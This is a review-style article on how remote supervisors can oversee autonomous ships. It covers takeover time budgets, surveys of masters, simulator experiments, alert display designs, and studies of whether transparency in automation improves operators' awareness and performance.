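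Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive display, which they have not tested, that would change what it shows to suit the situation and the operator. It would take account of traffic, weather, the quality of the communication link and the system's confidence in its sensors. It would also estimate the operator's condition from signs such as workload and response time, then choose among an overview, reasons, uncertainties, alternatives and instructions for an emergency takeover. This could suit a supervisor who had just come back to a ship after 50 minutes.

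An older experiment, *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, did test a display that adapted to its user. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) asked people online to complete three simulated missions, each involving a search of 15 buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and was right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting a gunman in light armour added another 20 seconds. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. A fuller one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the fullest also included seven thermal images that people could examine for themselves.

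The adaptive version estimated a person's trust from whether they followed the robot's advice, and their workload from how long they took to answer. It then chose a display to balance two goals:

total score = w × (score for correct decisions) + (1 − w) × (score for speed)

It never used the fullest display when w was 0.5, because the images took too long to examine. With w at 0.91 or 0.95, it used the images when it estimated that the person was very likely trusting the robot too readily.

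Akash and colleagues tested these settings in two studies, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. Among the fixed displays, the fullest led to the best decisions and the slowest answers. The adaptive versions fell between the simplest and the fullest on both measures. Adapting the display therefore let designers choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it did not beat the best fixed display on both.

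Even that result may not carry over to supervision. The participants were in the loop, making every decision themselves, and each decision gave the software new evidence about their trust and workload. A supervisor who has watched a ship sail normally for three hours may have given it none. A slow answer is also hard to interpret, since the supervisor could be overloaded, thinking carefully or out of the room.

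An adaptive display would also be one more thing that could change without the operator's input. Sarter and Woods described how pilots lost track of cockpit systems that changed their own settings. If the software classifies the operator as overloaded and moves a warning or removes an explanation, the operator has to work out what happened to the display as well as to the ship.

On this evidence, the safest choice is probably a shared traffic picture with a different opening view for each mode. Navigators would first see the traffic, while supervisors would first see the system's plan and any doubtful inputs that could change it. The display could also follow fixed rules for responding to events, which operators would learn in training. For example, it could show the recent history whenever they return to a ship. This would provide some of the benefit of an adaptive display without software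 that has to infer what operators are thinking. Researchers could test this design by giving people in both modes the same encounters with each opening view, and making the system's plan wrong in some of them.

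## How can a supervisor take over in time?

A supervisor who takes control of a ship has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, choose a manoeuvre and order it. The ship then needs time to respond. Simulator experiments and a survey of ships' masters give rough figures for some of these delays. Designers have tried to shorten the delays with displays that bring a supervisor up to date quickly and routines that keep the supervisor informed about each ship before anything goes wrong.

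### Adding up the delays

An intervention succeeds only if

noticing + orienting + deciding + acting + ship's response ≤ time available

Orienting means working out what the ship and the traffic are doing. The time available runs from the start of the problem to the accident.

Suppose a ship misses a turn and heads for a shoal 2 miles away at 12 knots. It will reach the shoal in ten minutes. Its supervisor is busy with another ship and takes four minutes to notice. Orienting takes two more minutes, choosing a new course takes one, and taking control and giving the order takes half a minute. If the ship then needs two minutes to turn clear, the total is nine and a half minutes, just within the ten available. At 18 knots, the ship would reach the shoal in 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the same supervisor would be nearly three minutes late.

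It matters which delay a designer reduces. In this invented example, an alarm that cut the noticing time from four minutes to ten seconds would save the faster ship with about a minute to spare, but a display that halved the orienting time would not save it. The supervisor can also gain time by slowing the ship as soon as something looks wrong, before knowing what it is.

On the Royal Majesty, almost all of the time went on noticing. On the Manawanui, most of it went on orienting.

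In a handover, the system detects a problem and alerts the supervisor, while in a takeover, the supervisor detects the problem and steps in unprompted. An alarm can help the supervisor notice the problem almost instantly in a handover, but a takeover depends on the supervisor already looking at the right ship.

### What ships' masters remember

On conventional ships, something like a handover happens when the officer of the watch calls the master to the bridge. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself until then. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) used this similarity in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* to estimate how long a person needs to take over. They surveyed 47 qualified masters, 38 of whom had answered emergency calls, on average about 11 times in their careers.

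The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Wróbel and colleagues also asked about particular emergencies.

| Emergency call | Time to reach the bridge and understand | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

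In the most stressful cases, this left an average of five minutes for deciding, acting and the ship's response, but some masters said they could need as long as ten minutes in an emergency. Nine said five minutes, and most of them had last worked on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

The masters took about as long to respond to the most stressful call as to the most recent one. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that the masters hurried to the bridge every time and found out only there how urgent the problem was. If so, a call for help should include how much time is left. More experienced masters did not report shorter response times.

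A supervisor ashore may already be at the desk, while a ship's master may have to get dressed and climb several flights of stairs to the bridge. According to Wróbel and colleagues, studies suggest that people already in the control room need about 20 seconds or more to take over. But the master has a colleague on the bridge who can explain what is going on. In the 37 most stressful cases for which masters rated both, they called the officer's handover effective in 27 and the bridge alarms effective in 18. A remote supervisor would usually have only the alarms and the screens.

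All of these figures come from memory, and people seldom time themselves in an emergency. The survey also included only masters who were still available to answer it, so it may leave out some of the calls that came too late.

### Short warnings, extra ships and boredom

An experiment can control how much time people get. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, asked 32 participants to supervise simulated vessels and step in when something went wrong. They varied five things:

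- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
- whether the participant monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes first
- whether there were one or three vessels to supervise
- whether the critical period lasted 20 or 60 seconds
- whether a decision support system was available.

Each participant completed a handover and then a takeover. Participants performed worse with three vessels, with the shorter period, and without decision support. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. Participants' boredom depended on how long they had monitored, but this had only minor effects on their performance.

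*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of milliAmpere2, a small research ferry, to estimate how much each factor contributed to errors in taking control. The time available mattered most, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had advance warning. Boredom made a difference only in combination with the time available, and experience made no significant difference. The two papers share authors and examine closely matching factors, so they probably analyse the same experiment and should not count as two independent results.

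The finding about boredom is plausible, because a bored supervisor might lose a few seconds looking up and remembering which ship is which. That delay hardly matters with 60 seconds available, but it could decide the outcome with 20. In an earlier version of the Veitch paper, with the same title, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) also reported that monitoring time affected performance when combined with time pressure. They reported that gamers had an advantage under some combinations of vessels and decision support too, but the published summary doesn't include this claim.

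The effects of such combinations are hard to establish with 32 people. Five factors with two settings each make 32 possible combinations, so a design that used them all would have one person in each. Comparing 20 seconds with 60 would then have 16 people in each group, but comparing bored people under time pressure with everyone else would have only eight people in the first group. The evidence for the effects of the number of vessels and the time available is therefore stronger than the evidence for any interaction between two factors.

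Half an hour is also a mild test of boredom. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, people can keep up effective attention for about that long, and a normal watch lasts eight times longer. The handover also always came before the takeover, so participants already knew that things could go wrong. A supervisor who has had three quiet weeks might do considerably worse.

The time limits may not suit large ships. Twenty seconds could be enough to stop a small ferry, but a loaded tanker would barely have begun to turn. The tanker's supervisor would have to give the order minutes earlier to get the same result.

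### Finding out what changed

People who return to supervising a ship after doing something else have to find out what happened while they were away. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) tested a display that did part of this for them. The simulated vessel used dynamic positioning, a system that controls the thrusters to keep a vessel in one place, for example beside an oil platform. If the system fails, the vessel may drift into the platform.

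Twenty-two students with no experience of the job watched nine numbers, including thruster power, wind strength and the distance from the intended position. Each student completed 12 scenarios of about five minutes. In half of them, the student had to stop watching the numbers for roughly the last two minutes and do an unrelated task that took up memory and attention. A loud alarm then sounded, and the student chose one of six responses, ranging from "OK" to "Detach". Students could consult the rules linking the numbers to the correct response at any time.

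In half the scenarios, a large arrow appeared beside any number that had risen or fallen significantly. The arrow stayed on the screen even if the number then settled, so a student who had been away could still see that it had changed.

| Condition | Correct responses | Average time for a correct response | Reported mental effort (0 to 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interrupted, no arrows | 80% | 14.6 seconds | 50 |
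| Not interrupted, arrows | 70% | 14.8 seconds | 53 |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26.4 seconds | 79 |
| Interrupted, arrows | 78% | 23.9 seconds | 67 |

The interruption slowed students by about 12 seconds and made them much less accurate. With the arrows, they regained nearly all of the lost accuracy but only about a fifth of the lost time. The small gain in speed is uncertain, because it was barely significant in a one-sided test and the main analysis found no significant effect of the arrows on speed.

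Van der Kleij and colleagues explain this by dividing recovery into two steps. A person first has to remember what they were doing and why, and then find out what has changed. The arrows helped only with the second step. On a ship, a supervisor might see from an arrow that the speed had dropped, but would still have to remember that the ship was supposed to slow down for a pilot.

It is less clear from the experiment whether the arrows hinder people who have been watching all along. Some students complained that the arrows were distracting. Van der Kleij and colleagues conclude that the arrows increased the workload of uninterrupted students, but the difference was only three points out of 150, and they report no separate test of it. The drop in correct responses from 80% to 70% was not statistically significant. Showing the changes only after an absence would avoid the problem.

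The arrows were always accurate, and the students knew that an alarm would sound at the end of each scenario. They only had to choose from a list, not steer. The 24 seconds therefore include the time needed to get oriented and make a simple decision, but not the time needed to act or for the ship to respond. Someone who had been away for 50 minutes instead of two would probably need longer.

### Deciding with someone else's plan

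Decision support helped Veitch's participants, but a proposed manoeuvre may save time only because the supervisor accepts it without much thought. An experiment with poor advice tests this problem more directly.

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) told seven final-year deck-officer students that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre. The students knew where the ships were but had no details of the traffic around them. When a ship needed help, the system raised a red flag and the student went to the controls of a bridge simulator. The student then had at least a minute before the ship had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

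An electronic chart showed a proposed route, and the autopilot would follow it unless the student intervened. The students thought software had produced the route, but an experienced navigator had drawn it. Each student faced eight situations modelled on real traffic where ships cross a ferry route in a Norwegian fjord. In four of them, the proposed route was deliberately worse than it could have been, although it would not have caused a collision.

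Afterwards the students rated the system on scales from 0 to 100%. On average they gave it about 60% for both accuracy and reliability, but 44% for how comfortable they would be relying on it in critical decisions. Individual comfort ratings ranged from 16% to 75%. Two students said no suggestion had misled them, although half of the suggestions had been poor.

One of the poor suggestions shows how a plan can slow a supervisor down. Two ships were approaching from starboard. The route passed behind the first ship, then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but it appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. A route line on a chart doesn't show where other ships will be when the ship gets there, so the student had to work that out under time pressure.

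All seven students asked for a function that simulates how the situation will develop, much like the "play ahead" function the Swedish navigators liked. Four wanted to know which collision rules the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. These requests are reasonable, but a simulation takes time to watch. A supervisor with a minute left could probably watch ten seconds of it, but not two alternatives played in real time.

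Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students followed the poor advice or how long they took to decide, so the experiment can't show whether a minute was enough. Following the route also required no action, so a student who let the ship continue might have judged the plan acceptable or run out of time.

### A display for someone who has just arrived

Thomas Porathe, a design researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, proposes a "Quickly Getting into the Loop Display" in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (2022). This screen opens when a ship requests help and shows only what the supervisor needs to catch up. Its layout is always the same, so operators can learn in training where to look.

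In his example, another ship is approaching from the port side. It should give way but shows no sign of doing so. The supervised ship is the stand-on ship and has so far held its course and speed.

| Element | What it shows in the example |
|---|---|
| Border | Orange for a warning. Yellow would mean information and red an alarm |
| Problem icon | The other ship's type and size, drawn from the angle at which it would appear from the bridge |
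| Countdown | 36 seconds until the system acts, as a number and a shrinking chart |
| Visibility and weather | An eye symbol for daylight and visibility, a 15-knot wind from the northwest and a 2.5-knot current to the south |
| Rule applied | Rule 17, which allows the stand-on ship to act when the other fails to give way |
| Planned action | A turn to starboard, which the supervisor can also order at once |
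| Picture | A chart or camera view of both ships |
| If nobody answers | The ship carries out the planned action when the countdown ends |

The problem icon comes first because a supervisor switching from another ship doesn't know whether the problem is a collision risk or an engine failure. Other icons stand for mechanical failures and hazards such as shallow water. Visibility has its own symbol because it changes which rules apply. Rule 17, for example, doesn't apply when fog hides the ships from each other. A supervisor who sees the restricted visibility symbol next to Rule 17 can tell that the rule is wrong without analysing the traffic.

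The countdown shows the supervisor how urgent the situation is and when the default will take effect. The masters in the survey apparently could not judge the urgency until they reached the bridge. Porathe wants the ship to act in any case, so that it still has a plan if the operator is slow or the radio link is lost.

A later paper, *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023), adds alternatives that the supervisor can choose with a click. For example, if the other ship radios that it is about to turn, the supervisor can select that route for it and the system will plan again. Porathe also thinks the crew of the Viking Sky should have been able to defer the engine shutdown. That might have helped if the engines could have kept running for the half-hour or so the ship needed to reach sheltered water, but nobody could count on that with so little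 oil.

Porathe doubts that remote operators who seldom steer will stay skilled at steering by hand. The supervisor would therefore normally order a heading and speed or move the route on the chart. As a last resort, the supervisor would press a button on a joystick to suspend the automation and take direct control. Doing both with one control could prevent a mode error like the one on Manawanui.

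The display is an untested design sketch. Porathe based the first version on desk research, without consulting users, because of the pandemic. The 2022 paper leaves testing to future studies, and the 2023 paper reproduces the sketch without reporting a test. The experiment with arrows gives the design some indirect support, since it found that a simple cue could help interrupted people choose correctly. Porathe's sketch explains the present problem and the plan but doesn't show what has changed since the supervisor last looked, which the experiment suggests is an omission.

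*Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2021) proposes the display for decisions one to ten minutes ahead and says that the software should take full responsibility for split-second ones. The 36 seconds shown in the example fall short of that range, though the countdown may have started well above 36, since the drawing shows only one moment. The interrupted students took about 24 seconds to read nine numbers and look up a rule, even with arrows to help them. A supervisor who first saw the screen at 36 seconds and took as long would have about 12 left to judge a manoeuvre and override it.

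Porathe also points out a more serious limit, which is that the display opens only when the system has detected a problem. It can then speed up a handover, but if the system misses the problem, the display stays closed and can't prompt the supervisor to take over. On the Royal Majesty, it would have stayed closed all the way to Nantucket. If the system misdiagnoses the problem, the display shows irrelevant information and the supervisor loses time on it.

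### Ten minutes on each ship

The alternative is for supervisors to keep track of their ships all the time. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned merchant ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, planned a shore centre on this basis, and Porathe led the design work. The centre would oversee about 100 ships from three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. In open water with little traffic, each operator would look after six ships on the hourly schedule that Zhang and colleagues describe, with ten minutes to check key values on each ship.

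Regular visits reduce the orienting time, because the operator saw every ship less than an hour ago and knows roughly what it was doing. An operator who visits six ships an hour also has less chance to daydream than one waiting for an alarm, although the checks could become a habit that requires little thought.

The visits do much less for noticing. Suppose a problem begins at a random moment and raises no alarm. There is a one-in-six chance that the operator is looking at that ship. Otherwise the next visit is up to 50 minutes away, or 25 minutes on average. The average delay over all cases is

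(1/6 × 0) + (5/6 × 25) ≈ 21 minutes

In that time a ship travelling at 12 knots covers more than 4 miles. A response that slow is acceptable for a gradual drift off course in mid-ocean, provided the operator compares the ship's position with an independent source, but not for a collision risk that develops in ten minutes.

Six ten-minute visits also fill the hour, so if one ship needs 20 minutes, the operator has to skip another that hour. Porathe has since joked that he would now plan for five ships and a ten-minute coffee break. He says no fixed number can be right, because the right number depends on traffic, weather, the condition of the ships and the operator's experience and workload. MUNIN also expected operators to take fewer ships as traffic increased.

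There is little evidence on how many vessels one operator can monitor. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden, notes the lack of empirical research. It divides 13 participants among groups with one, three and six vessels, too few people to settle the question. Veitch and colleagues found that three vessels were already harder to supervise than one, but their participants had far less time to respond than an operator would usually have on the open sea.

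A centre could use both regular visits to catch slow problems and a quick-orientation display to deal with sudden ones. Neither would help with a sudden problem that the system misses, unless the operator happened to be visiting that ship at the time.

### The last-minute backup

Critics argue that a person can't be a reliable last-minute backup, whatever the display shows. *Command and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, a study of keeping shore operators in the loop, warns that when a complex and opaque system suddenly fails, a highly stressed operator may be unable to find the cause and recover in time. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships, and the results suggest that limits of human perception could cause problems even when every part of the system works reliably.

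Porathe gives the example of Air France flight 447. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. They had to make sense of confusing displays in the middle of the night, in an aircraft that had been flying itself. All 228 people on board died.

The experiment with arrows also supports the critics. Even with the aid, interrupted students chose the wrong response in 22% of cases. Trained operators should do better than students who had at most ten practice runs, but a safety system that failed even one time in 20 would still be poor.

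Porathe accepts much of this argument. He holds that the automation should never hand a ship to an unprepared operator, and he leaves open whether an operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" to get ready. He proposes giving the software a readiness level for each operator, indicating how long that operator may take to respond. If an operator was busy with another ship, the software could call the operator earlier or carry out its own plan.

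This shifts most of the burden back to the automation, which has to have a safe plan for every situation. Porathe admits that this will never be fully possible, but it is more realistic than expecting a person to find a solution in a few seconds that the software could not. The ship only needs a fallback manoeuvre that is safe enough to last until the supervisor is ready.

The time budget roughly determines when the system should call the supervisor. If a supervisor may need three minutes to orient and decide, and the ship needs two minutes to turn, the system has to call at least five minutes before the accident would happen. The ship must be able to handle anything that appears later than that without help. The three minutes should allow for a slow supervisor, because the time an average one needs would be too short in a large share of cases.

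In some places, no alert could reach a supervisor early enough. A kayak may emerge from behind a pier 30 seconds before a ferry reaches it, and the ferry's sensors may not detect it at all. An automatic stop helps only if the sensors detect the kayak. If they don't, there is little chance of preventing a collision unless somebody is already watching that ferry, with a clear view of the water and no other vessels to look after.

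## Does more transparency improve operators' performance?

Designers expect people to work better with a system if they can see more of its reasoning. Researchers have tested this for more than a decade, mostly on students choosing between two options on a screen, and occasionally on navigators or in a nuclear control-room simulator. More results favour transparency than not, but several experiments found no benefit. The evidence is stronger for people who decide on each of the system's proposals than for people who supervise it.

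### Measuring awareness and workload

The standard way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation and ask questions, as Avetisyan and colleagues did with their videos. In Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the screens go blank and operators answer questions on each level of awareness, from where the nearest ship is to whether it will pass ahead. Researchers check the answers against the simulator's record. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used SAGAT several times with people steering a coastal vessel through a simulated Baltic Sea.

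The method has weaknesses. After the first freeze, participants know roughly what to expect and may start watching for it. The blank screens also turn the test into a memory test. An officer who never memorises another ship's speed, because the radar always shows it, scores poorly even though the habit is sensible. With transparent displays, some answers are also on the screen before the freeze. If the display shows that the ship is about to turn to 030 degrees, and a question asks what the ship will do next, a better score may only mean that the participant read the display. A harder test is whether the display also improves participants' knowledge of the traffic.

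Other researchers ask people to rate their own awareness. One common questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks how much attention the situation demands, how much attention the person can supply, and how well they understand what is happening. The usual score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

so a display that makes the task less demanding raises the score even if the person understands no more than before. People also can't report a ship that they haven't noticed.

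Most workload measures are ratings too. On the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) added eye tracking and a second task, spotting targets. If a display takes up more mental capacity, people should have less to spare for the second task.

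### Sixteen traffic situations

In the experiment most relevant to ships, van de Merwe and colleagues tested their own displays with 34 navigators, who judged 16 traffic situations spanning two levels of complexity and four of transparency. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but none on mental workload. Its summary does not give the size of the effects. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

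The workload result is reassuring because the team had expected showing everything to overload a supervisor. But the result may not hold in a control room where the supervisor also has to watch other ships and answer the radio.

Judging prepared situations also leaves out much of what makes supervision difficult. A navigator given a situation to judge already knows that it deserves attention, and another will follow soon. A supervisor on a four-hour watch has to notice that a situation has begun, possibly on a ship they are not looking at. The experiment therefore gives evidence about alert supervisors. Researchers would have to run sessions lasting hours, in which almost nothing happened, to find out whether transparency helps bored ones.

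Madsen and colleagues tested their layered ship display with SAGAT and found that it did not improve awareness at every level. They also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This may come from the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described, since a navigator who can watch a simulation of the next ten minutes no longer has to work out what will happen. The experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

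### What the reviews conclude

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments from several safety-critical fields. Participants responded to a system's proposals, supervised a system, or only monitored one. The overall trend favoured transparency. For people who responded to proposals or supervised, the review found promising effects on situation awareness and performance without extra workload. It did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitored.

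In some of the experiments in the review, people with more transparent displays accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. In others, they began steering drones away from a hazard sooner, or took less time to check a plan for a helicopter and drones working together. The results varied with the task, the type of system, and how closely the designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

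Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the sizes of effects across studies, seem to lead to different conclusions. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as evidence that people can use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, without taking longer or having a higher workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

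Rajabiyazdi's result doesn't rule out a benefit, since ten studies with very different results can be compatible with either a useful average effect or none. The average may not be very informative anyway, because "more transparency" can mean a diagram that saves people a calculation or a paragraph they have to read under time pressure. We have little reason to expect both to have the same effect.

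*Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) draws on 100 studies, but these also cover interface design and regulation, so a larger number of studies doesn't necessarily mean more evidence on performance.

### When people decide

Most experiments on accuracy concern the in-the-loop mode, and many come from Australian researchers who have used the same task for several years. In this task, a participant chooses which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender proposes a vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other.

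*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 of these missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The Recommender was wrong a quarter of the time. The less transparent display showed how the Recommender weighed the importance of speed, fuel and discoverability. The more transparent one also showed how it had calculated its advice and what effect it predicted the conditions would have. With more transparency, students used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster, and reported less workload and more trust. The researchers did not measure situation awareness.

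The gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the correct advice and from being better overall at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. It sounds as if these students must also have caught more of the Recommender's mistakes, but that doesn't follow. Researchers often measure the ability to tell the two apart with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of correct proposals that people accept, F is the share of incorrect proposals that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

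Suppose students accept 80% of correct proposals and 40% of incorrect ones, and a new display raises the first figure to 90% but leaves the second unchanged. d′ rises from about 1.1 to 1.5. Over 100 missions, 25 of them with incorrect proposals, the students make about 82 correct choices instead of 75, but they still accept ten of the 25 incorrect proposals.

This would be a real improvement for an officer using decision support, because rejecting a good proposal can lead to a worse manoeuvre. It would help a supervisor much less, because a good plan goes ahead without the supervisor's approval and the supervisor is there mainly to stop bad ones. We can therefore learn little about supervision from accuracy in a laboratory unless the researchers also report how often people rejected bad advice.

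Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, repeated the comparison in two further studies. In their earlier experiments, more transparency had improved accuracy by an average of 0.43 times the typical spread of individual improvements (d = 0.43). If those improvements follow a bell curve, about two people in three do better with more transparency and the rest do worse. The researchers calculated that the first study needed 73 students to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

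They found faster decisions but no improvement in accuracy. A small sample doesn't convincingly explain the lack of improvement. The earlier experiments may have overestimated the benefit, or it may depend on details of the task. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of all their work with this task, transparency still improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but only for one kind of choice.

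Some other experiments in this mode found no benefit. Rajabiyazdi tested a machine-learning system that advises when equipment needs maintenance. The experiment had 24 participants and found no evidence that showing the reasons for a recommendation improved how people relied on it or how well they performed. An experiment this small could have missed an effect like the one in the vehicle task, so it is weaker evidence than Tatasciore and colleagues' result.

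In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) used a simplified ship collision avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. In one experiment, the instructions explained which features of an encounter the aid considered. Participants followed its advice more and performed better. An officer can learn this kind of information before going on watch, so it needs no space on the display. In a second experiment, they put estimates of the aid's confidence beside its recommendations, but the estimates brought no benefit.

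Wright and colleagues tested whether explanations discourage complacency. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles. An agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, and participants had to decide on each one, so they were in the loop for those decisions. Some suggestions were wrong, and accepting one of these counted as a sign of complacency.

In the first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not the alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. When they also saw ambiguous information, they became more complacent again, performed worse, and were worse at judging when to trust the agent. In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference.

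Differences in what participants could see for themselves may explain these results. A participant who knows nothing about the alternative route depends on the agent's reasons to judge a suggestion, while one who can see the hazards on both routes can compare them directly. An officer with a good radar picture and a clear view from the bridge may likewise gain less from an explanation than an operator ashore, although neither experiment tested this.

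### When people supervise

A study of the US Army's squad robot, for which Chen and colleagues designed their route icons, had a disappointing result. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. Each student watched the robot move along a set path on a map and answered questions about what it was doing. The first group saw only the robot's current status. The second also saw which parts of the terrain would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus its predicted status and the uncertainty.

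Boyce and colleagues expected awareness to rise with each addition, but neither awareness scores nor workload differed significantly between the groups. Only the middle group's trust in the robot increased during the experiment. The researchers still concluded that such displays could improve soldiers' trust and awareness. The trust result gives that conclusion some support, but the awareness scores do not.

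With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also asked students to follow a small vehicle on a simple map, which they may have managed well without help. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review of five early experiments, describes a later study of this kind in which Selkowitz and colleagues improved situation awareness by showing an agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes. The benefit disappeared when they added information about uncertainty. Theirs was the only one of the five experiments that measured situation awareness.

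Nuclear control rooms provide a more realistic test. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments. In the first two, operators performed better when the automatic control of individual plant components was made more transparent. In the third, automation took over whole procedures, and a more transparent display did not bring the same benefits. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

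This is the most worrying negative result for autonomous ships, because a collision avoidance system is more like software that works through a procedure than like a valve controller. But it doesn't prove that transparency fails when automation is in control. In the third experiment, separate displays showed what the automation was doing, and these may have helped operators less than the same information on their picture of the plant would have. Van de Merwe and colleagues, by contrast, drew the system's plan and its assessment of other ships on the radar picture.

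*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger benefits in an experiment that combined both kinds of work. Twenty-two students used an assistant that recommended uncrewed vehicles, and also monitored a system that kept a vessel on its path and chose how to respond to abnormal readings. The monitoring task was adapted from the one van der Kleij and colleagues used to test their arrows.

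| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 75% | 82% | 0.8 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 17.5 | 22.6 | 0.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 42.1 | 36.4 | 0.9 |
| Self-rated difficulty keeping track | 13.8 | 11.8 | 0.6 |

The effect on correct responses is nearly twice the 0.43 from the Australian experiments. One likely reason is that the more transparent displays did some of the students' work. The assistant's more transparent display showed the completed calculation, while the other gave only the formulas. The vessel system analysed its abnormal readings to help with the diagnosis instead of just pointing them out. These features are useful, but the students may have improved because they had less to calculate, not because they could see how the system worked. Lower demands would also raise the SART score directly.

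In a separate experiment with 12 students, Xu and colleagues compared monitoring one system at a time with monitoring two at once, keeping the total number of tasks the same. With two systems, the workload score rose from 39.8 to 48.3 and self-rated awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Both changes are larger than the improvements from transparency in the other experiment. The comparison is rough because the groups were small and different, but it suggests that a company shouldn't count on a better display to make up for giving each supervisor more ships.

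Sorted by mode, the main experiments look like this:

| Mode | Experiment | Result of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | More accurate, faster, less workload |
| Deciding | Tatasciore and colleagues, two new studies | Faster, but no more accurate |
| Deciding | Pharmer and colleagues | Better with an explanation beforehand, no benefit from confidence estimates |
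| Deciding | Wright and colleagues | Less complacency with little information about the routes, little effect with more |
| Deciding | Rajabiyazdi | No evidence of a benefit |
| Both | Xu and colleagues | More accurate, higher self-rated awareness, less workload |
| Supervising | Van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators | Effects on awareness and performance, none on workload |
| Supervising | Madsen and colleagues | Awareness did not improve at every level |
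| Supervising | Boyce and colleagues | No difference in awareness or workload |
| Supervising | Skraaning and Jamieson, third experiment | Earlier benefits not repeated |

Fewer rows cover supervising, and their results are less consistent. None of these experiments reproduced a whole watch, so even these results come from people who had good reason to pay attention.

### Clutter, delay and unwarranted confidence

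Critics of highly transparent displays worry that the extra information will hinder operators. Bhaskara's review gives them some support. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance in the five early experiments, but in some of them adding still more made performance worse.

The problem may lie more in the kind of information than the amount. In Wright and colleagues' work, the harm came from ambiguous information, and they suggest that giving operators more information about the task could reduce some of it. Designers can also replace text with pictures. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which people with a highly transparent display had a lower workload than those with a moderately transparent one. The researchers think this was probably because they used icons and graphics, while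 most earlier displays relied on text.

Another way to reduce clutter is to let operators open the details when they want them. Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose the level of transparency for each mission. The students chose the higher level on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but they were no more accurate than with either fixed display. They also didn't ask for more information when the stakes were higher. This is a concern for layered ship displays, which depend on supervisors knowing when to open the details. However, the higher fixed level didn't improve accuracy in these studies either, so the students had little to gain by choosing it.

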